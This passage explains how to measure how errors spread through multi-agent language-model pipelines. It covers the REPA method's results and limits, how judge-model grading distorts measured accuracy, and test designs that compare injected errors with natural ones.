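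Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, estimate typical multipliers from data instead of looking for the worst case. Their method, REPA, has four steps:

1. Run the workflow on a question, then run it again with an injected error and everything else the same.
2. Have a judge model compare the two versions of each agent's input and output. It scores from 0 to 1 how much they differ in factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the source and relevance.
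3. For each agent, fit one set of numbers that predicts how the incoming differences change its whole input, and another that predicts how a change in its input affects its output.
4. For a new question, measure the difference only where the error enters, then calculate its effect through the rest of the workflow.

In symbols, an agent that receives the differences **f** has

**x**<sub>in</sub> = *A***f** and **x**<sub>out</sub> = *M***x**<sub>in</sub>,

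where *A* and *M* are tables of non-negative numbers. With only one kind of error, suppose the injected error scores 0.8, the cheap model passes on 0.6 of any difference and the expensive model 0.5. The predicted difference in the final answer is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. If the error reaches the expensive model by two routes, REPA adds their contributions.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used six workflows, including a simple chain, a debate and a vote. Each workflow ran on one of three Qwen models, so no cheap model passed its output to a more expensive one. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 means that REPA ranked the situations in exactly the right order. Direct regression predicts the final difference from the injected one without modelling the agents in between.

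| Model in the workflow | REPA | Direct regression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.47 |

REPA was hardly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the effect. On scores from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. REPA is therefore more useful for deciding which weakness to fix first than for predicting how many answers an error will make wrong.

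Part of REPA's advantage may come from knowing where the error entered. The researchers fitted one direct regression to errors injected at a single agent and errors in the input that all the agents shared, without telling it which was which. This matters a great deal. Errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, while errors at a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. A separate regression for each case would have been a fairer comparison. (A cheap filter at the start of a pipeline is more like the shared input, because every later stage depends on it.)

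The researchers also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten sets, seven of them on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 over the ten sets and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A good ranking didn't guarantee a good estimate of size. On photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39.

### Choosing where to repair

To test whether REPA could guide repairs, Yu and colleagues disabled agents in the 14-billion-parameter workflows by telling them to return only a placeholder. Each repair method could restore one agent's instructions. Accuracy was about 0.17 with the faults, 0.31 after the repair REPA chose, and 0.32 in the healthy workflow. REPA did better than choosing an agent at random, always repairing the last agent, or repairing the agent whose output had changed most.

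This test is much easier than finding a distorted summary, since a placeholder is obvious to any reader. The method also needed a record of the same workflow running correctly. It used a separate calculation that works backwards from missing content, so its success doesn't validate the forward predictions in the table above.

In another test, with nothing disabled, REPA chose one agent to receive retrieved evidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points over no retrieval, with 16 percent more tokens. Compared with giving the evidence to every agent, choosing one agent used 55 to 60 percent as many tokens and scored 2 points lower with the 9-billion-parameter model and 4 points higher with the 122-billion-parameter model. The accuracy loss was larger with the 14-billion-parameter model. This supports having only one well-chosen stage re-read the source, at least when the model is good enough.

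### What REPA assumes

REPA assumes that doubling an error doubles its effect, and that a larger error never has less effect than a smaller one of the same kind. But in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with altered passages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted blatant changes much better than subtle ones. Because REPA uses straight lines with non-negative slopes, it can't represent a model that accepts a false date of 1966 but rejects 2106.

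The scores also come from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It agreed well with a joint reference from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on invented content (0.60). This check used a newer scoring procedure than the predictions did. The older procedure also gave the judge information about the intended error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. If the judge relied on it anyway, the measured effects may look more regular than they were.

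An owner trying the method should plan on about 100 paired runs per agent. In the researchers' test, estimates from 100 runs varied about a fifth as much as estimates from 5 runs. This roughly matches the square-root law for random samples, so quadrupling the number of runs should halve the uncertainty.

### When the judge is also wrong

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but longer answers usually need a person or a judge model. Suppose the judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones. If it does so equally in both arms, the measured difference between them shrinks by a factor of

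0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85,

so the 16-point loss looks like 13.6 points. An owner who knows the two rates from a sample marked by people can divide by 0.85 to correct for this.

The judge's errors distort the measured loss more when their rates differ between the arms. A wrong answer based on a fluent summary may look more convincing than other wrong answers. If the judge rejects only 80 percent of the wrong answers in arm B, the measured accuracies are 86.5 and 75.5 percent, and the loss seems to be only 11 points. The owner should therefore have people grade a sample from each arm without telling them which arm an answer comes from.

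The choice of judge also adds uncertainty that adding more questions doesn't remove. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models assess 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, each using five versions of the instructions. With 2,000 pairs, a conventional 95 percent confidence interval, which uses one judge and one version of the instructions, contained the target value only 78 percent of the time. An interval that also allowed for the choice of judge and instructions contained it at least 95 percent of the time.

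The conventional interval fails because a larger sample makes it narrower without moving it closer to the target. In simplified form, if judges differ by a standard deviation of σ<sub>J</sub> and individual items by σ<sub>I</sub>, the uncertainty in an average over *N* items and *J* judges is

√(σ<sub>I</sub>²/*N* + σ<sub>J</sub>²/*J*).

Suppose that a set of 200 questions contributes 2.5 points of error and the choice of a single judge contributes 3, for a combined error of 3.9 points. With 2,000 questions, the questions contribute only 0.8, but the combined error is still 3.1. Using three judges on those 2,000 questions lowers it to 1.9.

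Messing found that judges were the main source of uncertainty in a safety test with 141 items. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular items for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 5 percent.

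The coverage test used the average verdict of all three judges as its target, not the truth. If every judge makes the same mistake, their average is precise but wrong, and Kim and colleagues found evidence that strong models do share mistakes. Still, averaging brought the verdicts closer to those of human voters, raising agreement from 67.0 to 72.5 percent on one scoring scale.

Formatting faults can outweigh all these effects. In a multiple-choice test, Messing dropped one version of the instructions because it didn't tell the models to reply with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the instructions from 2.7 to 70 percent. Before comparing arms, the owner should read some of the failures to check that the answers are really wrong.

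### Matching the test to the error

Omissions, false positives and distorted summaries need different comparisons:

| Error | Test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Omission from a summary | Arms A, B and C, with questions about details that a summary might drop | Accuracy on the same questions |
| Item lost by a selecting filter | Planted anomalies | The share that survives each stage |
| False positive | Run the expensive model with the filter's whole selection, then with the irrelevant items removed | Changes in the answer, and the extra cost |
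| Distorted summary | Change one claim in a correct summary and leave the rest alone | Whether the final answer adopts the false claim |
| Error in a longer chain | Mark every stage, or fit REPA to paired runs | Repairs and damage at each stage |

An owner without labelled questions can use the mutual-information score to compare summarisers, but it doesn't measure how far an error travels.

The false-positive test also needs a run with neutral text in place of the irrelevant items, to control for length. For distortions, the owner should also run the unaltered summary twice, because some answers will change between runs even when the summary stays the same.

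### Injected errors and natural ones

Injecting errors is convenient because the owner knows exactly what is false and can add as many errors as the test needs. But a cheap model's own errors may spread further than injected ones.

A cheap model's own errors can be harder to notice than planted ones, partly because they fit the surrounding text better. Yu and colleagues told a model to plant errors by changing a concrete detail with a "minimal fluent edit" and leaving unrelated content alone. The rest of the text may then contradict the altered detail, as when other figures in a financial report expose a false amount. A cheap model that misunderstands a record tends to make the whole summary consistent with that misunderstanding, so there is no contradiction to notice.

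Natural errors also cluster on difficult material. An ambiguous drug name may mislead the cheap model, and then the expensive one even if it re-reads the record. Errors injected at random fall mostly on easy passages, where the expensive model can more easily correct them, so they can understate propagation. Injected errors can also overstate it if the owner always changes the fact that decides the answer, since many natural errors concern details that nobody asks about.

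The owner can test natural errors by correcting them instead of injecting new ones. For each of the 50 inadequate summaries in the example above, an expert restores the missing or distorted fact and changes nothing else, and the expensive model answers again. If 30 of the 38 wrong answers become right, and hardly any do when the model reruns on the uncorrected summaries, then about 30 of the 50 natural errors, or 60 percent, caused wrong answers. The owner can then inject similar errors into adequate summaries. If only 40 percent of those cause wrong answers, tests with injected errors underestimate how often natural errors do so in this pipeline.
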